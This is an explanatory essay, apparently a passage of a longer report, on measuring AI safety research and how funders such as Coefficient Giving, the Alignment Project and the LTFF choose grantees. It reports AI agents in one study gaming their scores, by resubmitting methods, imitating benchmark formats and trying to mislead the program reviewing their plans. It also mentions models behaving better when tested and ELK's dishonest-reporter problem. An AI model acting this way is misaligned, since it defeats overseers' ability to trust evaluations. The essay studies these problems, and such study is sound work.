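These correlations compare different models, so a benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful for testing a method on a single model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches the facts. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.96 across chat models, but researchers can still use it to isolate an improvement in calibration when they try several techniques on the same model.

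Later work on AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, has found a weaker link between safety and capability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate phones. General performance correlated at 0.91 with whether a model took any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with whether the action was safe. A model can therefore look harmless because it lacks the ability to act.

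Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that agent-safety benchmarks cannot substitute for one another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score of 18 models on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it was the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless on another test, R-Judge. A program that labels every R-Judge record "unsafe", without judging any of them, gets a headline score of 2*π*/(1 + *π*), where *π* is the share of records that are unsafe. With *π* at 0.527, that score is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

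Small samples are another problem. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks among their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. The phone study tested only eight models, so its figure of 0.24 could also change a great deal with a larger sample.

Even a sound benchmark score is hard to convert into harm prevented. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for already known risks and 79 per cent relied mainly on pass rates, which don't measure how bad each failure is. The paper suggests multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by how common such requests are. In its data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of requests about self-harm and 4.9 per cent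 of hateful ones. Hateful requests are also more common, so the adjusted rates are about one in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference instead of a twofold one.

Models may also behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that safety scores would then be upper limits on how safely a model acts in normal use.

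### Adoption, expert ratings and later jobs

Adoption seems a reasonable thing to count, since a safety method that no developer uses cannot prevent much harm, but it can mislead funders because developers may adopt work for the wrong purpose. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions with clear answers as an ordinary question-answering test to compare with its ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the clear questions mostly followed capability, with a correlation of 0.77, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. A funder that counted adoption would have taken this as a success.

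Expert ratings depend on experts agreeing about what is good. In the first round of ACX Grants, described in Astral Codex Ten, three biology proposals received the highest possible rating from one reviewer and the lowest from another. Some of these disagreements were about the science. In others, one reviewer was excited by what an idea would let people do with viruses, while another worried that terrorists would do it. Averaging the two ratings would make such a proposal look mediocre, though neither reviewer thought it was.

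Endorsements can be even less reliable than ratings. Alexander was impressed that the Harvard biologist George Church advised one applicant, until others made the same claim. A reviewer who worked for Church explained that he was very kind and bad at saying no.

Some funders look at whether past recipients now work in AI safety. Ren and colleagues describe scalable oversight, an area that has attracted researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they do not fully understand. Supporters think nobody could control a superhuman system without it. Ren and colleagues conclude that many of its methods are actually general capability work. If they are right, a funder that counted a past recipient's job in this area as a success would be counting faster AI progress as a success. However, their evidence comes from the benchmarks the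 area used in 2024, and later work may differ.

### Hidden work, harmful work and disputed problems

Other sciences also have poor proxies for output, but their funders can usually assume that a researcher with an important result will publish it. AI safety researchers sometimes have good reasons not to. Yu and colleagues note that a model's internet training data may include the questions from a public test, so a test can lose its value once it is online. Someone who finds a way to get weapons instructions out of a model may tell only the developer, so her work could be very useful but add nothing to her CV.

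AI safety research can also do harm. If a new training method halves how often an AI agent makes a dangerous mistake, but companies then use the agent three times as much, the number of dangerous mistakes rises by 50 per cent. A method for making models follow instructions may mostly make them more capable, and so bring dangerous systems closer. Whether a method will do more good than harm is hard to predict, because greater capability makes some accidents less likely but misuse more damaging.

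The possibility of harm changes the value of finding productive people. In an invented example, a project does one unit of good if it turns out well and three units of harm if it turns out badly, which happens with probability *h*. Its expected value is

(1 − *h*) − 3*h* = 1 − 4*h*.

| Chance of harm | Expected value, ordinary researcher | Expected value, researcher ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
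| 20% | +0.2 | +2 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.2 | −2 |

If the chance of harm is above 25 per cent, a funder does more damage by finding better researchers. The example also weakens the case for microgrants, because a small grant limits the funder's financial loss but not the harm the project can do.

Researchers also disagree about which problems matter. Ren and colleagues list opposing arguments for several areas. For example, some people want AI systems to learn ethics because competition will otherwise push developers towards ruthless systems. Others think any attempt to write down human values will distort them, and a powerful system will then pursue the distorted version. Ren and colleagues consider such arguments an unreliable guide and prefer to measure how safety properties correlate with capability. But a correlation can only indicate whether a property is distinct from capability,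 not whether it matters. Two reviewers could therefore agree that a project had achieved everything it promised, and one could value it at $1 million and the other at nothing.

### Automated and human researchers on the same problems

Measurement is easier when researchers agree on the problem and can write a test for it. Chen and colleagues chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and "jailbreaks", in which a user disguises a harmful request to get a model to comply. For each failure they picked a small open model and three to five benchmarks. Teams of five AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to train the model, and saw how each scored. Every method got about half an hour of training on one processor, and none could use answers from a stronger model.

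The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap between its starting score and 1. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 40 per cent of one gap and 10 per cent of another scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 per cent. A method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This rule would not catch a method that raised safety scores by making the model more capable, although half an hour of training probably cannot make a model much more capable.

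For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for the same benchmarks. The participants averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and Chen's team implemented and scored the ideas.

The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. For all ten failures, the agents' top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

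Chen and colleagues see the agents' result as support for a division of labour, in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them, and not as a direct comparison between people and AI. The human researchers each had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four human ideas only about one. Stronger researchers with more time might also have done better.

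Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction. All the agents first read the same research literature, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary.

The agents also gamed the measure, as people do when money depends on it. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts produced a winning method, but the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection.

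In an early trial on a much larger system, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the released model's 72 per cent. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training. Anthropic's blog post on the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

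### A prize for an unsolved problem

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tried paying for ideas on a problem that has no such test, "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows. In one example, an AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief hacks the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the picture looks normal. The people want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the AI's internal state. An honest reporter would tell them what the AI knows, but training could also produce one that predicts what a person watching the picture would believe. Both would give the same answers in every case that people can check.

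In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals for training an honest reporter. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a method that survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if it did not solve the problem. A promising idea that ARC had not considered could win $50,000. When ARC posted a new counterexample, later entries had to survive that one too.

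One winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the AI's internal state changes only a little. Suppose the thief covers the camera with a fake picture, a little faster on each attempt. A reporter that predicts human beliefs will say the diamond is gone until the switch becomes too fast for the camera to record, and then suddenly say it is safe. An honest reporter would keep saying it is gone. ARC replied that an AI might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change a lot in response to a small change in the AI's state.

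According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several proposals contained ideas that were new to the judges, but most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC had not expected the proposals to be so similar. It admitted making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that losing was not a consistent sign that a proposal had little value.

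The rules worked because a counterexample is much easier to check than a solution. The judges could explain exactly why a proposal failed, but a proposal that survived might still have had a flaw no one had found. ARC also wanted to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute, and a count of winning ideas would not include that benefit.

### Paying after the results are known

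Under retroactive funding, a funder waits until a project is finished, then pays what it thinks the results are worth. Researchers still need money at the start, so supporters propose that investors provide it. *What happened to impact markets?*, a 2026 post from Manifund, credits Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who founded ARC, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, with proposals of this kind.

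An investor pays for a project and receives an impact certificate, which entitles her to any later payment. If she sees a 10 per cent chance that a funder will pay $300,000, she should be willing to spend up to $30,000. Investors therefore do the predicting, and those who predict badly lose their own money.

In 2023 Alexander and the prediction market site Manifold tried this with 18 small projects, mostly about forecasting. Investors put in about $33,000. After six months, five judges valued each project, and the median valuations added up to about $21,000. Even after the organisers raised two of the payments, only three projects made money for their investors.

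The projects were hard to value even when the judges could see results. One investor paid $300 for a university course on rationality and charity that attracted 60 students instead of the expected 10. Alexander could value it at $100,000 by guessing at the careers and donations that might follow, but the judges settled on $7,500. One judge thought an Indian journalism project deserved $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. That project was unfinished, so the judges had to make the kind of prediction that certificates are supposed to spare them.

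After three more certificate programmes in 2024, Manifund reported that investors had shown little interest and that it had found no case where certificates led to better funding decisions. The trials were small, and investors could not be sure that anyone would pay generously for good work. A large funder that committed to a budget in advance might get better results.

For AI safety, certificates have another weakness, which a larger budget would not fix. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $100,000 worth of good or $200,000 worth of harm. An investor can expect to collect $50,000 even though society should expect to lose $50,000, because she doesn't have to pay for the harm.

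### Which work a funder can check

Some AI safety research has output that a funder can check fairly well, at least in part.

| Kind of work | What a funder can check | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known failure | Whether the model improves on tests its trainers have not seen | Whether it behaves as well in normal use |
| Building a benchmark | Whether scores just follow capability, or a trivial strategy does well | Whether it covers the failures that matter |
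| Discovering a new failure | Whether other researchers can reproduce it | How much harm it could cause |
| Proposing a theoretical solution | Whether any known counterexample defeats it | Whether an unknown one would |
| Deciding which problems matter | Very little | Almost everything |

A funder that paid only for work it could check would get many fixes for known failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a particular danger in work that is hard to check. If people and AI agents overlook the same systematic errors, their research could look convincing and leave everyone wrongly confident that a system is safe.

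The easiest work to check is also becoming the cheapest to automate. Chen and colleagues' agents each cost about $4 an hour in AI usage, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If agents take over more of this work, funders will increasingly pay people to choose problems, design tests and find flaws in arguments, and will have much less output to count when deciding whom to pay.

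## How AI safety funders choose recipients

Funders of AI safety research have few reliable measures of output, but in 2026 they have much more money to give away than before. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

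The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors, estimates what other funders will give. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Expected AI safety funding in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 |
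| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | $20 million | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | $4 million | 1 |

These add up to about $1.8 billion and 107 staff, or roughly $17 million per person. New wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give away, according to an estimate cited by EA Funds, a group of charitable funds.

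All of this funding is categorical, because the funders have reserved it for AI safety. They choose recipients in very different ways.

### An open competition: the Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, charities and companies. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, universities, non-profits and companies can apply, but individuals cannot apply alone. Applicants first send a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they will deliver and 200 on the budget, plus a list of five earlier pieces of work. The institute judges these forms on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and whether the team is likely to deliver.

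Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor". A panel independent of the sponsors then assesses the full applications. Each organisation that contributes money may also score them by its own criteria.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for its first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is less than 8 per cent of all applications and 59 per cent of the shortlist. The grants totalled £27 million, an average of £450,000, and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon's cloud computing business also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that helps to fund the programme.

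The two-stage process probably saves applicants a lot of work. If the short form takes two days and a full proposal takes 25, the first round took about 70 days of applicants' time per grant. It would have taken more than 330 days if all 800 had written full proposals. But two days may be too low when £1 million is at stake, and the NSF's experiment with preliminary proposals barely reduced the total workload.

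The sponsors make the competition fairer to newcomers, who may have a good idea but not know what alignment researchers expect to read. They also make the final proposals slightly less informative, because a panel reading a well-argued plan cannot easily tell how much of the argument came from the applicant.

The institute attracted some researchers from other fields, as it had wanted. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Myers's study of NIH calls suggests that getting a scientist to move far from her earlier work can take several million dollars, so grants of up to £1 million probably attract mostly people who can use their existing methods. Some may have planned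 to do the work anyway. A smaller scheme, described in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, tries to avoid funding such work by asking for research that would not otherwise happen.

The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. This limits hidden action, because a team that stops working soon stops being paid. Paying in arrears also suits a university with cash reserves better than a new non-profit. If a team finds that its idea is wrong, it presumably has to renegotiate its milestones, while the holder of a Canadian Discovery Grant could start on something else.

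Some people and companies involved in the fund have an interest in its choices. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The guidance does not mention any role for the board in scoring, but it allows contributors to score applications. Contributors include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. An AI developer could therefore influence who gets money to study the weaknesses of systems like its own.

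The institute could learn a lot about its judgement from the 41 shortlisted teams that it turned down. They had the same four weeks of help as the winners, so after three years, specialists who did not know which teams had won could compare their best work with the winners'. The fund also grew by £12 million during the competition. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the increase for about 27 more. If the institute kept its scores, it could check whether the funded projects nearest the cutoff did worse than those at the top. NIH's heart institute made this kind of comparison after receiving stimulus money. With groups this small, though, the institute could detect only a large difference.

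More funding rounds would help, but the next one is in doubt. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that applications would reopen in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. A team that narrowly missed out on funding doesn't know when it can reapply, and a researcher considering a change of field cannot count on a second grant.

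### Specialists who look for recipients

Coefficient Giving relies more on its staff than on competitions to choose recipients. In May 2026, its AI team described three sources of grants in a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Some proposals arrive through open calls or other routes, and staff often reshape them. Staff also renew earlier grants and encourage the best-performing grantees to expand. Finally, they look for gaps in the field, decide what sort of organisation could fill each one, and recruit someone to found it.

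The team has shifted towards recruiting founders because it had received no good applications for many of the gaps it saw. Recruiting takes far more staff time per dollar, and the team closed one of its open calls to free up time for it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* extends the search with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes the older route. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Staff then asked promising applicants for a fuller plan and budget, spoke to them by video, and aimed to decide within about two months of the application. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million.

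The call listed 21 research areas and marked the ones that staff most wanted to fund, including "control evaluations", which test whether people could control AI systems even if the systems worked against them. The funder set a high bar for three other areas, including conceptual work on the risks of advanced AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more capable than people. These are among the hardest kinds of work to check. The funder acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, so a good idea in an unfamiliar area may have had a worse chance than an average one in a familiar area.

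Decisions have become faster since then. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. His Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is excellent evidence that he can judge mathematicians, but much weaker evidence that he can judge which mathematics will make AI safer.

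Two people's opinions are a noisy basis for a large decision, especially since the second person relies partly on what the first has found. But the investigator may know far more than an NIH reviewer, because staff can question applicants, ask former colleagues about them and see private information about how earlier grants turned out.

Renewals are hard to judge when the new grant is much larger, because a good record on a small budget does not prove that additional money will achieve as much per dollar. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Both have strong reputations, but Epoch's grant is more than twice what it received from Coefficient in the previous four years. Coefficient asks its grantees how they could use more money, which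 should reveal some of their plans, but few organisations would say they had enough.

Coefficient could test whether its specialists choose well by having them write down, before each grant, what they expect the recipient to achieve and how likely it is. If about 70 per cent of the projects they gave a 70 per cent chance succeeded, donors would have some reason to trust their judgement. Forecasts for rejected proposals would be just as useful, because a funder that follows up only its own grantees never learns which good proposals it missed.

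### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving that had almost no track record. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was one month old when it announced the grant in July 2026. The $160 million commitment is more than four times the combined value of all 60 Alignment Project grants.

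Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Resolution will pass on a small part of the base to other researchers and to shared services. Coefficient is its only funder for now. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory, experiments and AI systems that do part of the reasoning. It justifies a single large grant by arguing that AI developers work quickly, with large teams and plenty of computing power, while most theoretical work on alignment happens at universities and small non-profits. It wants a critical mass of researchers who work closely together, and it intends to pay well above academic salaries. If Resolution is right that it needs this scale, dividing the $160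 million among hundreds of researchers would not achieve the same result. Evidence on grant size from other fields mostly favours spreading money across more researchers, but it comes from studies of individual researchers and laboratories, not from attempts to build an institute quickly.

The conditional $52 million resembles staged funding, but it depends on whether Resolution can use the money, not on whether the first $108 million produced anything valuable. This condition is sensible because Coefficient will know within a year or two whether the hiring has gone well, while good theory may take much longer. However, Resolution could still qualify if it hired thirty excellent people and they proved nothing useful.

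Success will also be hard to define. Resolution says it will either make progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in, or find evidence of why alignment is hard. Either result would be useful, but without more detail, almost any outcome could count as one or the other, including a failure caused by poor research.

*Resolution* argues that theory can draw on more sources of ground truth than experiments that try to raise a score. This is partly right, since a computer can check a formal proof, but someone still has to judge whether the proof's assumptions hold for a real AI system.

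A single grant cannot show whether Coefficient is good at making large bets, but it could produce useful evidence if Resolution published a short list of problems now and described what would count as solving each one. Outside theorists could then judge the results in 2028 and compare them with what researchers elsewhere had done on the same problems. The comparison would give some idea of what would have happened without the $160 million.

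### Small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made much smaller grants. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820, averaging about $43,000. They totaled just under $35 million, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant. The fund supported many people whom larger funders would not consider, such as students and researchers with no employer. Most of its managers chose grants part-time while doing other work in the field.

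Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants, worth $12.16 million, between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37.4 per cent of applications, or half of those it did not reject at first glance. The median applicant waited 29 days for a response, but some waited far longer. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, one of the fund's managers blames these delays on growth. The fund went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, and it could no longer reliably answer urgent applications in time.

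When the managers disagreed, they voted. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a request for $99,330 to maintain websites and other shared services for AI safety. It passed with strong support from one manager, although two others who examined it closely thought it fell below the fund's standard. The fund generally leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that unusual enthusiasm predicts major successes better than mild approval from everyone. Wang's study of rejected conference papers found no support for this theory, although a fund manager who has investigated an applicant knows more than a conference reviewer does.

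Manifund, the charity that pays out ACX Grants, uses "regranting", in which it gives several people, called regrantors, a budget each and lets them decide alone how to spend it. The *Bulletin* counts 234 Manifund grants in 2025, made through regrantors and its other programmes. They were worth about $6 million in total, an average of about $26,000 each. Decisions can take only days, and Manifund publishes every project.

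Regranting avoids committees and uses what each regrantor knows about people in their own part of the field. Each grant has one person's name on it, but regrantors make too few grants for their records to show reliably who the good judges are. Suppose that two regrantors each make 23 grants, and that each grant has a one in ten chance of success if the first person makes it and a one in five chance if the second does. The second will have more successes only about 77 per cent of the time. To identify the better regrantors, Manifund would need several years of results, and evaluators who could agree on what a success was.

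The LTFF is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explains that they consider their other work more valuable. Some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals or companies, also created legal risks and took up too much time. They did not hand the fund's name to a new team because its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. This seems honest, but it means that nine years of experience may be lost unless they have written it down.

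The managers will supervise the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new programme that plans to hold a funding round about every three months. Each evaluator ranks the projects by priority, and donors then decide how much weight to give each evaluator. A donor who trusts one evaluator on theory and another on policy can therefore follow both instead of accepting a committee's compromise. If several donors want to support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $300,000 project, a donor giving away $10 million would pay $200,000 and one giving away $5 million would pay $100,000.

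The rest will start a new Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds, with full-time staff and grants typically below $150,000. The fund promises regular public reports, quarterly at first, and says that most of its grants will achieve little or nothing.

None of these programmes comes close to blanket funding. The Alignment Project's computing credits are for teams that have already won funding, and Open Philanthropy offered faster decisions on computing costs in its 2025 call but still judged each request. If the Alignment Project had divided its £27 million equally among 800 applicants, each would have received about £34,000, less than its smallest grant. The LTFF came nearest, funding half the applications it considered seriously. That is not far below the 63 per cent success rate for Canada's Discovery Grants, but Discovery Grants last five years, while many LTFF grants lasted only six months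 or a year.

### What became of the recipients

Zhang and colleagues describe what some LTFF recipients did with their money. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. He published several papers, and four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to accepted him. He finished early and did not need the whole grant. The money let him study instead of taking part-time jobs, but he already had perfect undergraduate grades and had led a student alignment group, so he might well have got into a good programme without the grant.

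Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical project. He and his co-authors found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks do not naturally follow them on hard ones, even when they probably have the relevant knowledge. The grant seems to have been good value, since the project produced a published paper and a benchmark, though Clymer's time cost much more than the processors did.

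A third case shows how experts can disagree about the value of finished work. Logan Smith received $40,000 for six months. Zhang and colleagues link his grant to early research on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Anthropic published similar research, and some independent researchers whom the fund had supported later joined the company. Zhang, the report's main author, considered this line of research one of the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in the field objected that both pieces of research came out at about the same time, and that only Anthropic's was convincing enough for others to build on. Zhang admitted lacking the expertise to settle this. If the critic is right, the grant may have changed very little, even though the research area became important.

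The fund chose these examples because it found them interesting, so they are not a fair sample. It also has no comparable account of the people it rejected. During the period the examples cover, 13 recipients, who received about $530,000 in total, asked the fund not to publish any report on their grants. Some may have been working on dangerous information, but Zhang suspects that others found it annoying to have their funding made public.

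Training programmes are also hard to evaluate. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni now work full time in AI safety or security. But it admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and people that capable might have found jobs in the field anyway. A job in the field is also a doubtful proxy for safer AI. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much of the 80 per cent is due to the training.

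The LTFF already has most of what it needs for a much better study. Its acceptance rates imply that it rejected about 330 applications after proper consideration between January 2022 and April 2023, roughly as many as it funded. That is more than three times the number needed per group in the earlier ACX example. Reviewers could look up what applicants in both groups have produced since, without knowing who received a grant.

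Comparing funded and rejected applicants would mix up the effect of the money with the managers' skill at choosing. Changes in the fund's bar could help separate the two. The bar rose at the end of 2022 because less money was available, peaked around September 2023, and later fell. Some people the fund rejected that September would have received a grant a few months earlier or later. If they did as well as similar people who were funded when the bar was lower, the grants made little difference. The Transformative AI Fund could collect this evidence from the start by recording a score for every application and contacting both groups each year.

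### Few judges and little time

Critics complain that a small group of people decides who can work on AI safety. Coefficient expects to provide more than half of the $1.8 billion, and the smaller funders are less separate than they appear. Jaan Tallinn, an investor, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and also donates to Lightcone Commons, as does Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient. Oliver Habryka, a former LTFF manager, founded Lightcone Commons, which has imported almost all the applications that the LTFF had permission to share. An applicant whom the LTFF rejected may therefore be judged by some of the same people again, even though having many small funders is supposed to give applicants a fresh chance.

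The funders are aware of the problem. The LTFF distanced itself from Open Philanthropy in 2023 to encourage a wider range of views. Coefficient has supported organisations whose leaders also want other donors, but other funding is scarcer.

Critics also want funders to publish their criteria and score every application against them, as many government agencies do. The Alignment Project does publish criteria. Much of the other funding depends on an investigator's written case or a manager's enthusiasm, which gives rejected applicants little to learn from and makes it easy to favour people who seem familiar. The LTFF replied that good grants depended on the judgement of people who did the same kind of work as the applicants. NIH's experience partly supports this, because its detailed scores did little to distinguish good proposals from each other. Written criteria would make bad decisions easier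 to spot, but might not improve the typical decision much.

The sharpest exchange is about how much staff time grantmaking needs. Coefficient said in a recruiting post that a new employee would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough staff, the money usually goes unspent. This puzzled one commenter, who has chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund hires people for a month or two, and they give millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund may be doing harm if it doesn't. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

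The post's author replied that a good organisation might still be short of money because it wants other donors, or because its extra work would be useful but not useful enough. It may also have found a use for more money only recently, when Coefficient had no time to reassess it, or it may still be in the queue. The author added that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and finding founders, which takes much longer than answering applications.

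The last two reasons largely support the commenter's point, since they describe good organisations waiting because nobody is free to assess them. The reply explains why Coefficient's staff are busy, but gives no evidence that a new organisation they create will do more than an existing one they could fund this month. The LTFF manager who announced the fund's closure doubts that more hours of evaluation are the main need. The manager thinks the field has a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others have underrated, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to become such a person.

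Other readers of the post complained about who gets these jobs. The author had said that people straight out of university often did well, citing four colleagues as examples. A commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Referral bounties could narrow the pool further if scouts recommend their friends, or widen it if Coefficient chooses scouts from places where it knows nobody.

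Coefficient could test part of the dispute quite cheaply by taking forty organisations waiting for a decision, choosing twenty at random, and having temporary evaluators spend a few weeks recommending grants for them. Permanent staff would handle the other twenty as usual. After two years, outside specialists could compare what the two groups had done, including the work that organisations gave up while they waited. Forty organisations are too few to detect a small difference, but if the quick decisions turned out about as well as the slow ones, Coefficient would have good reason to spend less time on each grant.
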